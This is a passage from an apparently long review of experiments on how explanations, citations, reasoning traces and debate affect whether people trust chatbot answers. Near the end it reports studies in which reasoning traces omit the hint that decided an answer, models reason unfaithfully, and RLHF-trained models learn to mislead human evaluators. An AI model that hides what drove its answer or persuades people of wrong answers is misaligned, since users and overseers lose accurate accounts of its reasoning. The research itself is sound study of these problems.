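| Explanation shown | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 0.31 |
| Written by people | 88% | 0.80 |
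| Written by BART | 82% | 0.71 |
| Summary of the answer | 74% | 0.30 |

These gains are large, but the explanations assess the answer instead of defending it as ordinary rationales do. They often open with a verdict, such as "This answer is irrelevant to the question." Li and colleagues scored accuracy against the original crowdworkers' ratings, and the human-written explanations come from the same feedback. A person could therefore score well by copying the verdict in the explanation, which is another form of leakage. With 120 judgements per group, the summary's five-point gain over no explanation could be due to chance.

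Li and colleagues point out that agreement can rise when an explanation misleads everyone in the same way. Suppose that two people independently accept an answer with probability a. They agree if both accept it or both reject it:

chance of agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If two people independently judge a wrong answer and each has a 50% chance of accepting it, they agree half the time, and half of their judgements are correct. If a convincing but false explanation raises each person's chance of accepting the answer to 90%, they agree 82% of the time, but only 10% of their judgements are correct. An explanation that lowered the chance to 10% would also produce 82% agreement, with 90% of judgements correct.

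In the before-and-after study by Joshi and colleagues, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) also rose, from 0.18 before people read a rationale by T5-Large to 0.24 afterwards. Even then, the majority was wrong on 44% of the questions.

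## Sources and explanations in chatbot answers

A chatbot's answer often comes with both a written explanation and links to web pages. In a 2024 experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong, while links helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. But most people never opened a link, and other experiments suggest that simply including citations makes people trust an answer slightly more.

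### Thinking aloud with ChatGPT

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o at the time. Each person thought aloud while answering a general knowledge question, a health or legal question and a maths problem. They could send ChatGPT as many messages as they liked and open any sources it gave, but they couldn't search the web themselves.

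ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of 48 cases, and people agreed with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and people still agreed with it in nine. They were about as confident in these nine wrong answers as in the right ones (6.2 and 6.0 on a seven-point scale). They then asked the same questions again with suggested prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. Their final answer changed in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19.

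Three features of ChatGPT's responses affected how much people relied on them: explanations, contradictions and sources. One participant said that a fuller explanation made an answer easier to rely on. ChatGPT contradicted itself, for example, by stating that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and also that both had hosted twice. Over both rounds, people reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases. One participant accepted ChatGPT's answer to a problem about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, then learned from a source that ChatGPT had the board size wrong.

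Many participants, especially those who knew little about language models, thought the explanations described how ChatGPT had reached its answers. One participant regarded a citation as an explanation in itself because it implied that the information came from the cited source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls this assumption unverified.

### Testing explanations and sources separately

Kim and colleagues then tested these features on 308 people in the United States. Each person answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" For each question, they saw one response from a fictional chatbot called Theta. They weren't told that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links, or with both. The researchers had GPT-4o write explanations for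 the right and the wrong answer to every question, and took the links from Perplexity.

In the table, accepting an answer means giving the same answer as Theta. Accuracy, sensitivity (d′) and leniency follow from the published acceptance rates.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance rate | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong acceptance rate | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
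| Accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Sensitivity d′ | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Leniency | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Rated justification, right answers (1 to 7) | 2.6 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Rated justification, wrong answers (1 to 7) | 2.8 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 5.4 |

The negative sensitivity comes from the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more likely. People who saw only Theta's answer therefore accepted more wrong answers than right ones.

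Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 5. Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases, so the clearest effect is that people accepted more answers overall. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The increase for right answers was not significant on its own, but the difference between the two effects was significant (p = 0.002), which is good evidence that sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

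Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of their benefit on wrong answers, raising acceptance of these from 68% to 77%. Whether the explanation is worth adding depends on how often the chatbot is right. At the acceptance rates in the table, people would judge answers more accurately with both than with sources alone if more than about 57% of the answers were right. If 80% were right, their accuracy would be about 69% with both and 65% with sources alone, though accepting every answer would give 80%. People would probably do better on ordinary questions, where their own knowledge is less misleading.

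When Theta gave an explanation without sources, people rated its justification 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so the ratings would not have revealed the problem with explanations. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. After a right answer, 71% wanted to ask one when the answer came alone, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation.

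Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source and 45 clicked every time they could. People who clicked rejected 37% of the wrong answers, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't click, and 20% when there were no sources. The researchers did not control who clicked, so part of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to click. Even those who clicked accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

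### How a contradiction can help

Theta's explanation of its wrong answer about Brazil contradicts itself. According to it, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gives are about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about 50%.

A reader can notice this contradiction without knowing anything about Brazil, and can tell from it that at least one of the statements is false. Here the figures also lead to the right answer. Another explanation stated that skin contains more water than lungs, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Such details give the reader something specific to check, as a false link in a QED explanation does.

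Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and none of the 12 for right answers did. People accepted 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, 70% when it was contradictory, and about 73% when there was no explanation. Compared with no explanation, a contradictory one at best slightly reduced how often people accepted wrong answers.

The researchers did not plant these three contradictions, which appeared in explanations for particular questions, so part of the 13-point difference may come from the questions themselves. Most people missed or ignored the contradictions, even though each explanation was only a paragraph long. Kim and colleagues suggest detecting contradictions automatically and highlighting them. This would not help with the other nine explanations, which were consistent but supported a wrong answer.

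### Longer explanations

People may trust an answer more simply because its explanation is longer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, using answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. People read a question, the model's answer and an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some questions were multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and others were trivia. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects.

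Steyvers and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. In a first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations, and their estimates had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence, which people didn't see, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. If the values for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions of equal width, this corresponds to a d′ of 0.3 to 0.4 for people and 0.9 to 1.1 for the models.

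A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the explanation's length and how sure it sounded. The shortest responses, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Short explanations added a reason in roughly 24 to 34 words, and long ones used roughly 64 to 115.

People were more confident with short explanations than with none, and more confident still with long ones. The extra text raised their confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Their AUC, which measures how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest responses. The data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to AUC as if it did.

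An explanation may not help a reader without expertise. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity, but its short, confident explanation was that velocity "is conserved in collisions". Momentum is conserved, but the carts' velocities change. A reader who doesn't know this may find the answer more convincing because of the false explanation.

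People sensibly gave lower estimates when the model sounded unsure. But in this experiment the tone did not depend on the model's real confidence, which probably made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also analysed separately the judgements where tone and confidence happened to match. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better. But on the multiple-choice questions, where people also chose an answer themselves, their choices were no more accurate.

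### Do citations earn trust by being there?

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the links led to good sources. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, also tested citations unrelated to the answer. They invited 303 people to ask ten questions each, had GPT-4 answer them, and showed zero, one or five citations. Some people got web pages that a search had found for the answer, and others got random pages from earlier participants' questions.

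People rated their trust from 1 to 10. The average was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five, and the difference between one and five was not significant. In a regression that controlled for age, education and similar factors, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but random ones raised it by 0.27 points less.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust. The gain from random citations is only about 0.13 points, and they report no direct test of it. With this many ratings, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. They found no significant difference in trust between answers with random citations that people had checked and answers with no citations.

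The lower trust in random citations is also hard to explain. Each citation appeared as a number, and people could see its web address only by moving the mouse over it. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. If only these checks lowered trust, ratings of the checked answers would have had to fall by almost three points to lower the overall average by 0.27 points. Yet the checked answers with random citations averaged 7.6, only about half a point below the average for all answers with citations. The people who got random citations may have been less trusting to begin with.

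Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment for *Human Trust in AI Search*. Their 4,927 participants, recruited to represent US adults, read Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Links to references raised trust by only 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, about half as much as coloured highlighting of uncertain statements lowered it.

In Li and Aral's study, bad links made no significant difference to trust. They conclude that references create trust even when invalid, but they replaced only one link in each altered answer. Five of the seven replacements were broken links, and the other two led to irrelevant pages. Someone who didn't click the replaced link could not know it was broken. The result suggests that people rarely notice a bad link, but it is weak evidence of how they would react if they did.

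People check sources more often when a researcher is watching. In the think-aloud sessions, they checked the sources for 64% of the answers that had them. In the online experiment by Kim and colleagues, they clicked on a source for 26% of such answers. In the one by Ding and colleagues, they checked sources for only 10%, even though moving the mouse over a citation counted as checking. Li and Aral don't report how many people opened a source. In their study, people who saw references clicked about 0.3 more times per page and spent six seconds longer on it, but the click count includes every click on the page, including those used to enter ratings.

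Merely including citations seems to increase trust somewhat, since average trust rose even though few people looked at them. Ding and colleagues also found that people trusted an answer less when they had checked its citations. The researchers interpret checking as a sign of distrust, but a disappointing source could also have lowered the trust rating.

More trust doesn't necessarily mean people accept more wrong answers. Neither study of trust measured this, and participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment accepted fewer wrong answers when they had good sources.

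### Planted flaws

Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, tested whether people notice when an explanation is bad. They wrote good and flawed answers to ten questions, such as how the US reacted to the Black Lives Matter movement. The flawed answers contained factual errors, were one-sided or covered only one aspect of the subject.

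Most answers came with three kinds of explanation: a source passage with the relevant parts highlighted, a confidence score and, where the answer had flaws, a warning about its limitations. In the noisy versions of these explanations, the passage was on the right subject but didn't support the answer, the confidence score was reversed and the warning was irrelevant.

The study had ten conditions with 16 crowdworkers each. Two conditions had no explanations, and the others combined good or flawed answers with accurate or noisy explanations, as text or with graphics. Each person rated ten answers on 12 statements, using a four-point scale.

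Flaws in the answers significantly changed ratings of correctness but not of completeness, factuality or fairness, even though the researchers had planted flaws of these kinds. Noise in the explanations lowered ratings of usefulness and changed ratings of fairness, coherence, satisfaction and several other qualities, but had no significant effect on ratings of correctness or factuality. Whether the explanations were shown as text or with graphics made little difference.

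Łajewska and colleagues infer that people judged whether an answer was correct without using the explanations to check it. Nobody mentioned the mismatched sources in their comments, although a source that doesn't support an answer is a reason to doubt that answer. Some people praised noisy explanations for encouraging critical thinking.

People may have given lower ratings with noisy explanations without noticing the noise. A good answer had a high confidence score and no warning when its explanations were accurate, but a low score and a false warning when they were noisy. Someone who believed the noisy score and warning would rate the answer lower. For flawed answers, noise made the confidence score high, so believing it would raise the rating. The averages therefore can't show whether more people noticed the noise or believed it.

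People found answers most useful without explanations, whether the answer was good or flawed. This differs from the result of Kim and colleagues, whose participants thought that explanations helped them decide. But Theta's explanations argued for the answer, while many of the explanations in this study gave reasons for doubt and all took extra effort to read. All the significant effects on the ratings of answers were small, and with 16 people per condition, a few unusually generous raters could have shifted an average noticeably.

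### Telling people which answer has sources

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, used only truthful explanations. In September 2025, they showed 21 crowdworkers pairs of answers, one of higher quality than the other, and asked which they trusted more. The workers then saw the same pair with explanations and judged again. Each of three types of explanation covered 100 of the 300 comparisons:

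- *Source attribution* listed the passages behind the better answer and stated that the other answer had no traceable origin.
- *Factual grounding* linked each statement in the better answer to its source and warned that readers could not reliably check the claims in the other.
- *Information coverage* stated whether an answer covered several aspects of the subject and named what the weaker answer might have missed.

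Of the 300 comparisons, people trusted the better answer more in 84 without explanations and in 165 with them. In 69 comparisons, they switched from the weaker answer to the better one, and most of the remaining gain came from people who had at first trusted both equally.

The paper's introduction names source attribution as the type that worked best, but in its results factual grounding caused the most switches (27), followed by source attribution (23) and information coverage (19). These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, and the types also came with different questions. Six of the 21 people supplied 60% of the comparisons, so the results depend heavily on them.

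Many of the explanations also came close to stating which answer to choose, much like the verdicts that raised accuracy in the study of Covid-19 answers. Even so, people did not favour the better answer in 45% of the comparisons. For source attribution and factual grounding, the weaker answer came from the model's memory, but it could be just as correct as one with sources. The study therefore shows that truthful explanations can lead people to trust answers with sources, but it does not show that they help people recognise correct answers.

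People's comments suggest that those who kept to the weaker answer often did so because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Some relied on what they already knew about the subject. They valued sources for facts and figures, but several dismissed them when the question was a matter of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best.

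## Reasoning traces and arguments for and against an answer

A reasoning model writes a long step-by-step text before it answers, and some chatbots show users this reasoning trace or a summary of it. A system can also give a two-sided explanation, with reasons to believe its answer and reasons to doubt it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared both with the usual explanation, which only defends the answer. They conclude that traces persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support the first conclusion, and their evidence for the second is weak. In other tests, the benefit of two-sided arguments ranged from none to large, depending mostly on what else people could see.

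### Five ways to present an answer

Palod and colleagues took their problems from JEE-Bench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, answered them. The researchers recruited high-school graduates online because they wanted people who could follow an explanation and would usually need one because they couldn't solve the problem themselves.

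Each person saw one of five versions:

- *Answer only*: the problem and R1's answer.
- *Reasoning trace*: the full text that R1 wrote before answering.
- *Trace summary*: a summary of the trace in under 250 words, written by GPT-4o-mini. This resembles what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users.
- *One-sided explanation*: up to 250 words on why the answer is correct. DeepSeek V3, a different model, wrote it from the problem and the answer alone, so it is a post-hoc explanation.
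- *Two-sided explanation*: up to 250 words from V3 on why the answer might be correct, and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect.

One problem is to find the integral of x² cos x ÷ (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. R1 correctly answers π²/4 − 2. Its trace uses a symmetry rule, then derives the rule again to check whether it is always valid. V3's case against the answer lists mistakes that somebody could make, such as a wrong sign near the end, which would give π²/4 + 2, but doesn't identify any that R1 made. Even a reader who knows little calculus might notice that this case is weak.

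Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. Everyone saw the same two right answers and two wrong ones, and the other four varied. Each group had 25 people, although the published percentages for the answer-only and two-sided groups fit 24. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement, and an on-screen reminder showed what a mistake would cost. Someone who accepted every answer would earn a $1 bonus, and someone who guessed would earn the same on average.

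Before seeing each answer, people said whether they could solve the problem. After judging the answer, everyone except the answer-only group said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached it.

### False trust

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

False trust, unlike the wrong acceptance rate, measures how often the answers a user accepts are wrong, but its value depends on how many of the system's answers are wrong.

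In the table, sensitivity and leniency follow from the published acceptance rates.

| | Answer only | Trace | Trace summary | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance rate | 60.4% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| Wrong acceptance rate | 54.2% | 54.0% | 51.0% | 58.0% | 46.9% |
| Accuracy | 53.1% | 60.5% | 57.5% | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| False trust | 47.3% | 41.9% | 43.6% | 43.9% | 40.9% |
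| Sensitivity d′ | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Leniency | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Said the reasoning helped | – | 56.5% | 64.0% | 83.0% | 72.4% |

The task was very hard. People who saw only the answer did little better than guessing, and no explanation raised accuracy much above 60%.

The answer-only and two-sided groups each accepted 110 of 192 answers. Of these, 52 were wrong in the answer-only group and 45 were wrong in the two-sided group, so the drop in false trust from 47.3% to 40.9% reflects a difference of only seven answers.

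### Do traces persuade without informing?

Palod and colleagues found that false trust was highest when people saw only the answer, and that every kind of explanation lowered it. Yet they write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. They attribute the high false trust in the answer-only group to people's limited knowledge of the subjects, but they assigned people to the five groups at random, so knowledge should have been about equally limited in all of them.

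The results don't support their claim that a trace also makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but practically the same share of wrong ones. If the trace had only made people more lenient, the same rise in acceptance of right answers would have raised acceptance of wrong answers to about 70%. It stayed at 54%, and sensitivity rose to about the same level as with the two-sided explanation.

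These results are consistent with traces informing people well or hardly at all. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, the difference between two groups' rates of accepting wrong answers is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. The difference in sensitivity between the trace and the answer alone is 0.41, give or take about 0.5. Half of the judgements of wrong answers also concern the same two problems, so one unusual trace could have shifted the result.

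The significance tests in Palod and colleagues' appendix all compare the two-sided explanation with one of the other versions. None compares the trace with the answer alone, the comparison needed to support a claim about the effect of traces. The trace and the two-sided explanation did not differ significantly in accuracy or in either acceptance rate.

Two of the 12 tests of people's judgements were significant. People accepted wrong answers more often with the one-sided explanation than with the two-sided one (p = 0.017), and they were less accurate with the answer alone than with the two-sided explanation (p = 0.032). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for 12 tests.

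Another problem with the second result is that its published confidence interval is probably too narrow. The mixed model used for the tests estimates that the odds of a correct judgement with the answer alone were 0.72 times those with the two-sided explanation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.97. A simple calculation from the counts, which treats all the judgements as independent, gives an interval of about 0.50 to 1.11, which includes 1 (no difference). Allowing for differences between people and between problems would normally widen it further. Palod and colleagues' own simple comparison of the two accuracies, a gain of 7.3 points, also has an interval that includes zero (−2.6 to 17.0).

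The researchers say that only the two-sided explanation led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than when they saw the answer alone. But the trace summary also did both, by smaller margins.

The explanation that led to the most accurate judgements depended on whether people thought they could solve the problem themselves. Among people who said they might solve it given time, accuracy was 64.0% with the two-sided explanation, 61.7% with the trace and 47.4% with the answer alone. Among those who said they couldn't solve it, accuracy was slightly higher with the trace (58.9%) than with the two-sided explanation (56.7%), although Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations for this group. The few people who said they knew the answer were most accurate with no explanation (80.0%), but the figures for this group are very unreliable. Its published percentages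 for the one-sided explanation fit a total of only 13 judgements.

### The most helpful explanation

When asked whether the reasoning helped them understand how the model reached its answer, people said yes most often for the one-sided explanation and least often for the trace. Only the trace comes from the process that produced the answer. V3 wrote the one-sided explanation without seeing how R1 had solved the problem. The ratings therefore measure how plausible each text seemed as an account of R1's reasoning.

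The published percentages imply that people found the reasoning in the one-sided explanation helpful for 84 of 100 right answers and 82 of 100 wrong ones. The ratings therefore barely differed between right and wrong answers, as was the case for Theta's explanations. People found the reasoning in the trace helpful for 62 right answers and 51 wrong ones. That difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with people noticing something wrong in some of the traces for wrong answers.

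People who found a trace helpful accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 36% for those who didn't. Palod and colleagues suggest that a helpful trace leads people to believe the answer. People's view of the answer may also affect how they rate the trace, since someone who has decided that an answer is wrong has little reason to call its reasoning helpful.

### What a trace tells its readers

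Even if traces help people judge answers, they may give a false picture of how the model works. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, people who read a trace could hardly tell which earlier sentence had affected a later one. They were right 29% of the time on average, and guessing would give 25%. Their accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 20.9% for Qwen-3's. The below-chance result suggests that some sentences in Qwen-3's traces looked influential when they were not, although there were only about 25 questions per model, so a few unusual questions could have caused it.

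Nobody in that experiment scored above 48%. People with a background in science or technology did no better than others, and neither did people who used AI often.

These results don't conflict with the higher sensitivity that Palod and colleagues found with traces from R1. Readers need knowledge of the model to tell which sentence influenced another, but they can spot an arithmetic error from the text alone, even if they misunderstand why R1 wrote that step.

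A trace may also leave out what decided the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as an answer suggested by the user. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the time. In these cases, the share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did.

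The exact rates depend on how acknowledgements are classified. Young used pattern matching and a panel of language models, and reports elsewhere that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. That difference is large, but much smaller than the 50-point gap between the best and worst models.

Users who see only the final answer learn even less. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only about 28.6% of the answers that followed them. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. But answers are normally much shorter than traces and leave out many things for that reason alone. The keyword search also probably found so many signs because it counted mentions of the hint, not just admissions that the hint decided the answer.

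Planted hints are an artificial test, but models can be unfaithful without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) searches for unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks with ordinary prompts. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and supports it with different reasoning each time. Someone who saw only one of the questions could find the reasoning sound. Reasoning models were more faithful than ordinary models, but not entirely faithful.

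### Both sides of a factual claim

Two-sided explanations let readers compare an argument for an answer with an argument against it. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested them on fact checking. Crowdworkers had written the claims to mislead other people, and half were true. For each claim, GPT-3.5 received ten Wikipedia passages, judged whether the claim was true and explained why. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. For the two-sided version, it explained both why the claim was true and why it was false.

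In five groups of 16 people, each person judged 20 claims. The table shows their accuracy separately for claims where GPT-3.5's one-sided verdict was right and claims where it was wrong. Not every group saw that verdict, but all of them judged the same claims.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the verdict was right | Accuracy when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
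| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the one-sided explanation was wrong, it misled people so badly that they would have done better with the claim alone. The two-sided explanation prevented much of this harm, but people did worse with it on the claims that GPT-3.5 had judged correctly. Over all the claims, people were 74% accurate with the one-sided explanation and about 69% accurate with the two-sided one, as calculated from the table. They were 73% accurate with the passages, but reading them took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the one-sided explanation.

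By these figures, people judge claims more accurately with the one-sided explanation when the model is right more than 60% of the time. In the study by Palod and colleagues, the threshold is about 64%. The answers in that study were right only half of the time, which favours the two-sided explanation. If GPT-3.5 had also been right only half of the time, people's accuracy would have been about 61% with the one-sided explanation and 64% or 65% with the two-sided one. That gap is close to the one Palod and colleagues found, so the two studies agree more than their overall results suggest.

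Part of the loss on easy claims may have come from hiding the verdict. The one-sided explanation showed people GPT-3.5's verdict, which they could follow, but the two-sided explanation did not. Palod and colleagues showed the model's answer alongside the two-sided explanation, so their test better separates the effect of the arguments from the effect of the verdict.

About 42% of the reasons people gave in their comments concerned which side was more convincing. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. The explanation in favour repeated that he ranked third, and the one against gave his true rank, fifth. Both cited Wikipedia. A reader who saw neither the passages nor a record book had no way to choose between them, and some people accepted the false claim.

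In another 27% of the comments, people said that the explanations for and against a claim had reached the same conclusion. One false claim referred to the only verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane*. GPT-3.5 labelled the claim true in its supporting explanation, but included the fact that there was more than one sled. At other times it declined to argue for the wrong side. These failures help readers, but a model that argues better would make fewer of them.

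People could also sometimes tell from the one-sided explanation itself that the verdict was wrong. When they rejected a wrong verdict, 41% of the reasons they gave were that the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 labeled a claim false and then described the events that made it true. Theta's figures for Brazil contradicted its answer in a similar way.

### Arguing about a story

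Researchers have also tested two-sided arguments on reading comprehension, using QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories. In the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, where excerpts helped people but arguments did not, hired writers defended either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. They earned 10 cents for each judge who chose the right answer they had defended and 50 cents for each who chose the wrong answer they had defended, which gave them a strong incentive to mislead.

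The judges had 90 seconds to search the whole story. With the story alone, their accuracy was 63–70%, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong option. It rose to 72–74% when the judges also saw excerpts that the writers had picked for both answers, and was 68–72% when the judges saw the arguments as well.

Judges were slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument. Ten extra words raised the share who chose it by about 1.2 percentage points, and each extra excerpt raised it by about four. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had mistrusted and ignored the arguments.

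The same group added a second round in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), because real debaters answer each other. Professional writers wrote rebuttals to the original arguments, and 16 judges, selected for their accuracy in a pilot, read both rounds. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer was bounty hunters, and the argument for it was that captors who want their captives unharmed are probably bounty hunters. The rebuttal was that the story never mentions any.

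Even with rebuttals of this kind, arguments did not make judges more accurate. After the second round, judges answered 72.2% of the questions correctly and 20.7% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Judges who had only the story and excerpts answered 74.8% correctly and 17.5% incorrectly. When the researchers changed the payments to encourage judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the share of wrong answers fell to about 13% with or without arguments. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was significant.

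Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of questions and got a very different result. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which could read the story, argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The human judges could not see the story. A program checked every quotation against the text and marked the exact ones as verified, and the judges were told to trust only those.

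Judges who saw a debate were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. When a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong in half of the cases, judges were right 78% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters did not affect the judges' accuracy.

The judges also knew fairly well when they were right. They were at least 75% confident in about two thirds of the debates, and they were right in 94% of these. However, Khan and colleagues had trained 30 people and kept only the 21 who agreed most with others and explained their decisions best.

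### Why the results differ

The table shows the share of correct decisions in each study. The figure for Si and colleagues' two-sided explanation is the calculated one. Abstentions in the two-round study count as not correct.

| | Both sides | One side | No arguments | What people could consult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 68–72% | – | 72–74% | Story for 90 seconds, excerpts |
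| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 72% | – | 75% | Story for up to five minutes, excerpts |
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 78% | 60% | Verified quotations in the arguments |
| Si and colleagues | 69% | 74% | 59% | Nothing else |
| Palod and colleagues | 60% | 58% | 53% | Nothing else |

The largest and smallest effects come from the same kind of question, so the subject matter can't explain the difference. The people without arguments had very different information in the two studies. Parrish and colleagues gave them the story and the best excerpts for each answer, so arguments could add only an interpretation of evidence that was already there. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people without arguments saw none of the story, so the debate added quotations as well as reasoning.

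Khan and colleagues did not test a group that saw the quotations without the arguments. Excerpts alone helped people in the one-round study, so a good part of the 28-point gain over the unaided judges may come from the quotations. The errors support this reading. Judges usually got a debate wrong because the debater defending the correct answer had chosen poor quotations.

The debate's ten-point lead over the single adviser is better evidence that arguing both sides helps judges, because both versions allowed quotations and had the same limit of 900 words in total. A judge who hears only an adviser arguing for the wrong answer may never see the passage that refutes it, while an opposing debater has good reason to quote that passage. But the adviser was wrong half of the time. As with the explanations of factual claims, the debate's advantage would probably shrink or disappear if the adviser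 were usually right.

Verification also matters. The false statement about Joe Torre looked just as authoritative as the true one. Khan and colleagues point out that if the debaters could invent quotations, the one defending the wrong answer could make up a different story. The physics and mathematics explanations had no verified parts either, which may be one reason why showing people both sides helped so little there. People could compare the arguments but had to trust the models for the calculations.

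A system with a trustworthy source should therefore show people the relevant passages for and against its answer. It is less clear whether the system should add written arguments, because none of these studies compared verified quotations from both sides with the same quotations plus arguments, on questions where people couldn't search the source themselves.

### Better arguments for wrong answers

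Khan and colleagues made the debaters and advisers in their experiment persuasive. For every turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments, and a second model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Further tests used language models as judges, so they are only indirect evidence about people. In those tests, judges made more correct decisions when the debaters were more persuasive, because the selection helped debaters defending the right answer more than their opponents. Judges made fewer correct decisions when a single adviser was more persuasive, because the selection helped advisers defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones.

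*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained on human approval learned to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the models' answers were wrong. A model rewarded only for correct answers gave more of them, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. In question answering, its explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

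## What the studies share and where they differ

The table compares eight experiments and protocols. Six measure whether explanations are useful, one measures how plausible they seem, and one measures whether sources support them. None measures faithfulness. Dashes mark studies with no known payment for accuracy.

| Study | Explanation | Question put to people | Quality measured | Share wrong | Payment for accuracy | Main result |
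|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamm and colleagues (QED) | Links between question and source | Is the answer correct? | Usefulness | 50% | – | 70% accuracy, 68% with the answer alone |
| Schuff and colleagues (HotpotQA) | Supporting facts | Does the explanation help you decide? | Plausibility | Almost none to nearly all, by system | – | No clear relation between leaderboard score and ratings |
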